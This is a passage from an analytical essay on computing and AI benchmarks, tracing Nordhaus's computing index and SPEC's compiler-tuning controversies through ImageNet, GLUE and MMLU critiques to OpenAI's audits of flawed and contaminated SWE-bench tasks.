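For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks that run whole programs. For those from 1984 to 1990, he used Dhrystone, a small artificial program meant to resemble typical computing work. For those from 1993 onward, he used the suites of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium of computer makers. The version in use when he wrote included data compression, chess, weather modelling and quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics.

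Joining measures of this kind is called *chaining*, and it relies on machines scored on both the old test and the new one. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used SPEC scores to study computing costs up to 2022, and converted between versions with the method described in Robert Munafo's *The SPEC Benchmarks*. One Cisco server scored 83 on an integer test in SPEC's 2006 suite and 9.86 on its counterpart in the 2017 suite. They multiplied every score from the 2017 test by 83 / 9.86, or about 8.4, to put it on the 2006 scale. A machine that scored 19.72 on the 2017 test therefore counts as 166.

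The conversion keeps the ratios between machines within each suite, but it assumes that the ratio of 8.4 from that one server holds for machines in general. With a server that scored 9.86 on the new test but 70 on the old one, every later machine's converted score would have been 16% lower. Such errors can accumulate in a series with many joins.

Nordhaus checked for this kind of drift. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds. Based on these times, Moravec's formula rates the machine as 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, while the chained index rates it as 410 billion times as powerful. A 15% gap is very small after a century of changing tests. But the check only compares the index with arithmetic, which is where the index started, so it cannot establish whether the index tracks the other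 things people now do with computers. Nordhaus argues that any bias there probably makes progress look too slow, because the machines of a century ago could not do today's tasks at any practical price.

### Growth since 1850

Nordhaus found that computing had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. In his summary table, raw power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after allowing for inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages.

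The highest of these estimates is 45 times the lowest, but over 156 years that gap changes the annual growth rate, which is roughly 20%, by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Errors in the early data matter little for the same reason. Estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three, which would make a ranking of calculators from the 1920s unreliable but changes the long-run growth rate by less than one percentage point.

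Growth was slow at first. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as powerful as a skilled clerk. Growth then accelerated sharply. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the most likely date of the change at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. From 1945 on, performance per dollar grew by about 57% a year, equivalent to a logarithmic rate of 45%.

The break in 1944 is probably real, even though the index switches from addition time to other measures in that year and a bad join could have created a false break. Nordhaus reports that from 1900 to 1978 his index grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed alone. The typical machine also went from less than one operating cycle per second before 1940 to about 25,000 in the 1940s, and that increase does not depend on how the measures were joined.

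Such growth does not mean that computers became trillions of times more useful. As computation got cheaper, people presumably put it to less and less valuable uses. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so for decades even very fast progress in computing had little effect on the economy.

### Are modern benchmarks multiples of one another?

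Nordhaus admits that SPEC's suites break an elementary rule of index construction, that tasks should be weighted by their value to users. Most benchmarks, including SPEC's, weight all tasks equally, even tasks like quantum chromodynamics, which he doubts take up much of a family computer's time. He defends using them on the grounds that modern benchmarks give different numbers but are "essentially scalar multiples of one another". If test B always gives three times the score of test A, both tests rank machines in the same order and show the same rate of improvement, so switching between them only changes the units.

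Nordhaus's own comparisons support this only in part. For thirty personal computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999, the logarithms of the scores on two PC benchmarks, WorldBench and SYSmark98, correlated at 0.96. Yet performance per dollar rose by 27% a year on WorldBench and by 46% on SYSmark98. With so few machines over eleven months, the difference could easily be chance. A ten-year comparison is harder to dismiss. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 68% a year on WorldBench and by 86% on Nordhaus's index. Over the decade, that compounds to a gain of about 180 times on WorldBench and 490 times on the index, although the two series also cover different machines.

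The disagreement became much larger after 2000. SPEC publishes separate scores for speed (how quickly a machine finishes one task) and throughput (how many tasks it completes in a given time). It also separates integer work, such as compressing files, from floating-point work, such as simulating the weather. Coyle and Hampton matched all four kinds of score to processor prices. The table shows their fitted rates as yearly changes in the cost of computing, and the last column gives the total change over the whole period.

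| SPEC measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer throughput | −44% | −22% | −11% | 530 times |
| Floating-point throughput | −45% | −21% | −9% | 430 times |
| Integer speed | −22% | −13% | −5% | 22 times |
| Floating-point speed | −30% | −17% | +15% | 15 times |

In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, a post about the work, Hampton (2023) rounds this to computing being 10 to 1,000 times cheaper than two decades earlier. The official US price index for semiconductors fell by a factor of 3.

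These measures do not rise and fall in proportion, and after 2015 some show floating-point computing getting cheaper while others do not. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI developers and the pandemic chip shortages may have pushed up prices, but the split between speed and throughput has an older cause. Until about 2004, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without using more power, and a faster clock speeds up nearly every program. When heat began to limit clock speeds, they put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Eight cores can run eight jobs at once, but they do little to speed up a single program whose steps must run in order.

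For machines with a single core, speed and throughput scores are multiples of each other, and Coyle and Hampton use this to put both on one scale. Nordhaus's claim therefore seems to have been roughly right for the machines he studied, which mostly improved in one respect. It stopped holding when manufacturers found a way to improve one kind of performance without the other.

The data needed to weight each measure in an ideal index, which Nordhaus lacked, are still missing. Coyle and Hampton had the same problem when they added graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems. Nobody had recorded how much computing people did on these chips, so Coyle and Hampton had to assume a share. Assuming it was 1% in 2006, computing as a whole became about 100 times cheaper after 2000 if the share grew by 10% a year, and closer to 300 times cheaper if it grew by 30% a year. SPEC's sample is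 also skewed, since companies mostly use it to test powerful servers rather than laptops or phones.

### Tuning for the test

Computer makers knew which numbers their customers looked at. Nordhaus suspected that some of the rapid growth in speeds on the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, came from tuning machines to the ranking's benchmark. Dixit, who worked for IBM, a SPEC member, was blunter: "Truth in benchmarking is an oxymoron because vendors use benchmarks for marketing purposes."

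Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 to test small machines, and it spends much of its time handling strings of text. Dixit lists its faults. It was so small that it fitted entirely in a processor's cache, the fast memory next to the processor, so it did not test how well a machine fetched data from its slower main memory. It finished so quickly on newer machines that timings were hard to reproduce. Nobody controlled the source code, so buyers could not be sure that two vendors had run the same program.

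It was also prone to distortion by the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. A compiler may skip any work that does not affect a program's output. SPEC gives the example of a careless benchmark that runs a loop a billion times and never prints the answer. A compiler that leaves out the loop can appear a billion times faster than one that keeps it.

Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded SPEC in 1988 to replace such tests. Its first suite, released in October 1989, contained ten programs, most of them real applications such as a circuit simulator and a widely used compiler. To score a machine on a program, SPEC divided the program's running time on a VAX 11/780, an older minicomputer, by its running time on that machine. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

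One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. Several companies bought or wrote compilers that rearranged this calculation into small blocks, so that the processor could reuse data already in its cache. A textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, gives the results for an IBM workstation. The new compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs. With it, the machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX did, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast.

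A geometric mean limits the distortion from a single program but does not eliminate it. A ninefold gain on one of ten programs raises the SPECmark by about 25% (a factor of 9^(1/10)). If that program is one of the six floating-point programs, the gain raises their geometric mean by 44%.

*Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, by Brian Case (September 1992), called the technique legitimate and useful in many settings, and a customer who multiplied large matrices would have benefited from it. But most of the other programs in the suite did not speed up, so the rise in the average greatly overstated what an ordinary user would gain. This fits Goodhart's law, since vendors had raised the score without much improving the general performance it was meant to measure. SPEC had chosen matrix300 to exercise a computer's memory system, but the new compilers rewrote the program so that it hardly used main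 memory.

This mattered more for comparing individual machines than for measuring long-run progress. At the average pace that Nordhaus found after 1945, a 25% gain is about six months of progress, which is too small to see in a series that rises a trillionfold. His index also starts using SPEC scores only in 1993, after SPEC had dropped matrix300. But a 25% advantage could easily have decided which of two workstations a buyer chose in 1991.

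### Rules and replacement

SPEC dropped matrix300 in January 1992, when it released new suites with twenty programs instead of ten. It also moved every program's input data into separate files. Matrix300 had kept its data in the program text, where an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer before the test began. SPEC's members voted not to publish a combined SPECmark because integer and floating-point work were too different to average.

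Scores fell by different amounts on the new suite. According to Case, the floating-point score of IBM's POWERstation 560 was 40% lower than on the old suite, while that of Sun's SPARCstation 2 was 17% lower. With these drops, two machines that had tied at 100 on the old suite would score 60 and 83 on the new one. Not all of the change was due to matrix300, because nine of the fourteen floating-point programs were new. Vendors kept quoting the old scores because they were usually higher.

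While the 1992 suite was in use, SPEC also introduced baseline rules to limit how much specialised compiler technology a vendor could apply. Its current suites still report both *base* scores, which allow only a relatively simple way of compiling the programs, and *peak* scores, which allow more elaborate tuning. Base scores are more useful to a buyer who will never tune a compiler.

Rules of this kind have not ended tuning. Decades after matrix300, SPEC decided that a version of Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one workload in SPEC's 2017 suite. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC effectively invalidated more than 2,600 published results by adding a note to them. It could do so because its rules gave it grounds to object and the published results listed the compiler used.

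The more lasting remedy is to change the tasks. John Mashey (1995) wrote in *gcc as benchmark?* that even good benchmarks degrade as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them", and sometimes because compilers improve. SPEC (2026) announced its latest suite, CPU 2026, in May with 52 benchmarks, and planned to stop accepting results from the 2017 suite six months later. It updated the programs it kept from 2017 with new workloads or newer code, and left out some others because they added little information beyond what the rest provided.

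Replacing tasks keeps rankings meaningful but makes long-term trends harder to measure. SPEC says that no formula converts scores from the 2017 suite to the 2026 one, and that the correlation between them is "far from perfect". Anyone who wants a long series still has to link the two sets of scores and accept the error. If SPEC had kept the 1989 programs, the series would have needed no links, but it would increasingly have measured how well compilers handled those ten programs.

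New tasks do not solve the weighting problem either. Computer makers dominated SPEC's early membership and voted on which programs to include. Requiring a two-thirds majority of the steering committee made it harder for one company to add a program that suited its own machines, but nothing in the procedure measured how much customers used each kind of program. SPEC claims more in its promotional writing than in its documentation. In a post about the 2026 suite, SPEC says that real workloads ensure "a direct connection between the benchmark results and what users will experience". In the documentation for the same suite, it recommends that buyers test their own application with their own data if they can, and does not claim that any standard benchmark can replace such testing.

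## ImageNet, GLUE and MMLU: how a test set becomes the definition of an ability

SPEC's members replaced their test programs every few years, partly because vendors tuned machines to them, whereas AI researchers made competition on a fixed test their normal way of working. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces this habit to the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, a US military research agency, promoted the *common task framework*. In this framework, an organiser publishes examples with their answers, competitors write programs that learn to predict the answers, and a referee scores them. The early tasks were speech recognition and machine translation, where it was fairly clear what a useful system would do.

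According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the "iron rule" of machine learning is that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. ImageNet came to stand for vision, GLUE for language understanding and MMLU for knowledge, all much broader abilities than speech recognition.

### ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, an English word database that others had built for different purposes. They found candidate pictures with image search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to confirm which ones matched each category. Because these resources were cheap and readily available, they could collect about 100 times as many images as the most popular test sets of the time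 contained.

The version of ImageNet that most researchers use comes from a 2012 contest and has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are kinds of dog. A program is given a photograph and must name its category. A thousand categories are few for a project that Li later called an "attempt to map the entire world of objects".

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up deep learning. Campolo (2025) notes in *State-of-the-Art* that such ranked contests gave researchers a scientific incentive at first and later a financial one too. Accuracy rose from 57% for AlexNet to about 85% for the best of the later standard models, and researchers began to claim human-level performance. According to Raji and colleagues, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing.

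The field turned to language rather than replacing ImageNet with a harder set of photographs. A new type of neural network, the transformer, could learn from almost any text on the internet.

### GLUE and MMLU

Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) in 2018. Its tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. Wang's team informally asked other language researchers to suggest tasks and received 30 suggestions. They dropped tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, and ended up with eight or nine.

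GLUE had a public leaderboard, where Google's language model BERT first showed strong results. Within about a year, models had outscored the non-experts who had taken the test. Wang and his colleagues responded in 2019 with SuperGLUE, which added question answering and other formats. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and said this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

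MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Many of the questions came from practice exams already online, and marking an answer only requires comparing a letter. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and its GPT-4 about 86% in 2023. By then developers routinely reported MMLU scores when they released new models, and company heads quoted theirs to shareholders. As top scores approached 90%, researchers built harder successors. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options instead of four, and *Humanity's Last Exam* collects questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

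Researchers built most of these successors because models were already scoring near the maximum on the old test, and they looked for tasks that current models failed. As with SPEC's suites, scores on the old and new tests are not directly comparable. A model that scores 40% on a test built from the failures of last year's models may understand language better than one that scored 85% on GLUE. Anyone who reads both numbers as "language understanding" would conclude that models had become worse.

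### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues compare ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The visitor walks through a room of carrots and a room of things found on a wall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

Raji et al. start with how the tasks were chosen. GLUE's tasks were whatever a group of colleagues found interesting and could license, whereas one would expect a test of general language understanding to base its tasks on a theory of what understanding involves. The tasks hardly touch on negation or on pragmatics, the study of how context changes what a speaker means. ImageNet's categories are no more systematic. Raji et al. also cite Kiri Wagstaff, who complained in 2012 that researchers had competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms without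 any visible effect on botany or mycology.

A deeper problem is that GLUE mixes abilities of limited scope with open-ended ones. Someone who knows how "not" and "all" work can use that knowledge in any English text, so a test of it can be reasonably complete. Knowledge of the world has no such limit, but a high score on GLUE's handful of tasks can look like evidence of it. Raji and colleagues argue that a bigger benchmark would not solve this, because it would still be finite.

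Every data set also reflects the places and languages it was drawn from. About 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only a percent or two each from China and India. If Li's team had searched in Hindi, they would have found quite different pictures of a "wedding" or even of "spice". GLUE covers only English. Raji and colleagues argue that the word "general" hides these limits, and that no finite data set with a particular origin can represent an unbounded ability. Treating a score on such a data set as a measure of that ability is therefore an error of construct validity.

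The error matters because people act on it. Researchers pursue whatever raises the score. In the 1960s, for example, AI researchers concentrated on the deep search methods that won at chess and neglected other approaches. Averaging across tasks also encourages people to treat a percentage as if it meant the same thing on every task. Wagstaff points out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, while someone picking mushrooms to eat might want 99% or more.

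Taken literally, though, the argument about finite data would also rule out exams and opinion polls, which draw sound conclusions from finite samples. Suppose a company picks 1,000 of last year's customer emails at random and a model sorts 800 of them correctly. The company can then estimate that the model would have sorted about 80% of the year's emails correctly, give or take 2.5 percentage points. It can do so because it knows which emails the estimate covers and each one had the same chance of selection.

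ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 categories. By the same formula, the chance error for a model with 80% accuracy is less than half a percentage point. But nobody can say which population of images this margin refers to. It describes how much the score would vary if one could draw more images from the same source in exactly the same way. It does not cover photographs collected differently.

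So the argument succeeds against generalising without a defined range of tasks, but not against generalising from samples. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as systematically designed test items, audits, and analyses of a system's errors. They give little attention to another possibility, which is to use Cronbach and Meehl's networks to argue from a limited test to a broad construct without random sampling. Such an argument needs a theory and a good deal of evidence, and GLUE's builders had neither, but finite data don't make it impossible.

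Their argument also applies mostly to claims about a system's level of ability. Someone who only wants to know which of two methods is better needs much less from a benchmark.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how far scores depend on the particular images in a test set. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They then ran more than sixty existing models on the resulting 10,000 new test images.

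Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, and the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The obvious suspect was *overfitting*: researchers had used the same test images for nearly a decade and might have kept whatever happened to work on them. If so, later models should have suffered more, since their designers had had more chances to adapt. But the results fell close to a straight line:

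new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model with 70% on the old images gets 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1, whereas overfitting would have shrunk it. The order of the models also hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets, while the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. Those two were only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

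Recht and colleagues thought that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones, even though they had tried to prevent this. They had measured the share of workers who agreed that each image showed the stated category, then picked new images whose shares matched the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in this step (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the shares were noisy. The pool of Flickr pictures was worse on average than ImageNet, so a high share was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, this time in the construction of the test rather than the choice of a model.

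Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. Workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matching new ones only 80.7%. After the researchers corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The correction makes the models look better, but it also makes claims about a model's level of ability seem less secure, because a labelling flaw that careful researchers had missed moved the scores by about eight points. Less faithful copies of a test set change scores more. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images. Pictures in the same category looked much less alike than in the original, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

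### Hardt's defence of rankings

In the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025), a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reviews the charges that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. In an essay of the same name for the institute, he writes, "All of this is true." But ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade, even though researchers kept reusing the same public test set, which statisticians had warned against. Hardt argues that this worked because rankings carry over to new data, even though absolute scores do not. If a benchmark is meant to pick the better method, its scores need not mean anything outside it.

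The best evidence for this is an experiment in Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* (2024). They built a data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 examples of each. The categories were arbitrary nouns not found in ImageNet. Software chose the images from LAION by their captions, with no human checking, so many labels were wrong.

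Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine network designs that had marked important advances, from AlexNet onward, and trained each one from scratch on the new data. This is a much stronger test than running finished models on new pictures, because those models have already learned from ImageNet. They also set the same tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting a network until it gave the expected result.

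All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, from about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains were almost the same. On both data sets, the best design improved on AlexNet's accuracy by about half. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet's on the two data sets, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.99.

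Wrong labels don't necessarily change how models rank on a test. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, and models never give the same wrong answer as the label. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 72%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 64%. Both scores are far too low, but the ranking is correct. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department, concludes that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect a single noisy label per item rather than several labels for fewer items.

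Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that a field which had competed on ImageNot would have recognised the same advances. The nine designs they tested can't quite establish this, because all nine were famous for doing well on ImageNet. The experiment leaves out designs that researchers abandoned because they did badly on ImageNet, and one of those might have won on ImageNot. Some of the nine, such as ResNet and DenseNet, also had very similar ImageNet scores, which Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

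ImageNet rankings become less reliable as the task changes. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in which ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on smaller, older image sets, but the exact rankings did not always hold. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) tests networks on predicting where people look in a picture. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better at this up to a point, after which the gains slowed. The most accurate ImageNet networks did worse than some in the middle, so the top of the ImageNet ranking was a poor guide to choosing a network for this task.

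Within image classification, though, the evidence for Hardt's claim is strong. It is a good answer to the charge that the progress was limited to ImageNet. It doesn't answer Raji and colleagues' main complaint, because ranking nine networks correctly doesn't justify calling the top network's score a measure of vision.

### Why the defence weakens for language models

Every network in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same training data, but language models learn from different collections of text, often secret, and some of these contain far more material resembling the test. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner call this *training on the test task*. It differs from contamination because the developer need not have used any test questions. A developer who adds thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions to the training data breaks no rule, but its model will probably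 do better on MMLU than an equally capable model without that practice.

To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt and two colleagues propose training every model a little further on the same task examples before comparing scores. When they did this, newer models lost most of their MMLU lead over older models trained with similar amounts of computation, which showed that much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for the test. Hardt's group has since found that model rankings, which often differ between language benchmarks when models are tested as released, become much more consistent after the same extra training.

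With equal practice, the ranking argument holds, but only for the question of which model would be better after some extra training. Researchers comparing training methods want to know this, but a customer who will use the model as it comes may care more about the unadjusted ranking. Outsiders also can't apply the method freely to the strongest commercial models, because they don't have access to the weights.

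Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute describes a second difficulty. Language models can attempt almost any task, so researchers combine many tasks into one ranking, and the result may depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on the third. With only these two models, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If we add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

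A third difficulty is that models are beginning to outperform the people who grade them. Researchers can use one model to judge another, but such judges favour their own answers. Researchers can also use a few human labels to correct the judge's scores statistically, but Hardt writes that when the model under test is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

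Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt about his book, reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Recht, who led the second collection of ImageNet, writes in *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on his blog argmin, that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation. He adds that he means this as a description, not a recommendation.

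### How researchers build benchmarks now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, out of 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its builders had chosen the tasks and what evidence they gave.

About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and another 27% relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it would do with larger ones. Fewer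 than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though Bean and colleagues counted an argument that the design reflected what users want as evidence. About 35% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, which are the kinds of checks Cronbach and Meehl had in mind.

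Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. The lack of these checks in the rest weakens even the ranking claims that Hardt defends. Suppose two models score 80% and 83% on different random sets of 500 questions. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If both models answer the same questions, the margin may be smaller, but a reader can't tell unless the paper reports it.

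These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review covers conference papers, not the tables that companies publish with their models. Still, an error of several points would not change the finding that nearly half the papers gave no reason to believe their benchmark measured what its name suggested.

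### Who chooses the tests and who relies on them

The people who make a test have some power over which systems count as good. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a study of 20 question-answering data sets in which the popular ones came predominantly from elite Western institutions and several contained too many questions about men and Western places. They also object to the influence of AI companies. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the test, did not disclose the funding until OpenAI announced o3, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

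Branford and Kraft also describe RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a language model produces hateful or abusive text, using scores from Perspective, an automatic rating service. Researchers have adopted this method as a standard, so in many assessments "toxic" now means whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including its known mistakes and biases. This resembles Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test, but without his plan to revise the definition later.

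Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and exclude outsiders. The ImageNet evidence shows that a famous and badly flawed benchmark can still identify better methods. Their argument about regulation is stronger. They write that the European Union's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act requires only an "appropriate level" of each and calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Somebody still has to decide what level is appropriate, and a benchmark score will be the easiest number to cite.

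Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI oversight already depends on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and they would rather have regulators govern through inquiry. Hardt's defence offers regulators little help, because they need to know how well a system performs in absolute terms. A hiring system that ranks above another on every available benchmark may well be better, but both could still reject too many qualified applicants.

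## SWE-bench: bug fixes as a measure of programming ability

SWE-bench tests models on bugs and feature requests that programmers had already dealt with in widely used software, whereas most of the benchmarks in the previous section consist of questions with fixed answers. *SWE-bench* (2023), a paper by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, introduced 2,294 such tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By early 2026 the leading models solved about 80% of the benchmark's best-known version, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

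### How a task works

Open-source projects keep their code in a public *repository*, often on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in an *issue*. A programmer who fixes the bug submits the change, or *patch*, in a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. The pull request often includes tests, short programs that check whether the software now behaves correctly.

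A SWE-bench task is built from the record of a past bug fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are used to check whether the model's patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library, where the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result.

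The projects' programmers had already described each problem, solved it and written the tests, so nobody had to invent tasks or mark answers by hand. But they had written the tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for other correct fixes.

### The Verified subset

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue mentions only that a setting has no effect. To pass the hidden test, a fix must issue a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

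OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3%. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. The developers estimated that 196 of these would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Even a perfect score would therefore mostly show that a model can make short repairs to a dozen Python projects.

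OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Its score also rose at each difficulty level, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. Scores also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. On another subset, SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

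SWE-bench Verified soon became the standard coding benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes American and Chinese developers competing for small leads on it. Epoch AI called the setup realistic and estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

### OpenAI's audits

Progress on Verified then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

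In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task is to improve diagrams of Python code, but its tests load a function named get_annotation, which is not mentioned in the issue, so a model that solves the problem under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were missing from the task description. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate bugs, but the task describes only one.

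OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so its figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. Even if every other task is sound, that is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model with no inside knowledge would have trouble scoring much above 84%.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned this parameter in training, from about version 4.1 of the software.

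To see whether other models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number. This shows that developers had trained these models on at least some of the tasks, but not how much that training raised their scores.

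OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a test on which rivals did well. That is possible, but OpenAI published examples that others can compare with the public code, and it soon criticized SWE-bench Pro just as strongly.

### The short reign of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and more varied. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard and wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it expected the benchmark to give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

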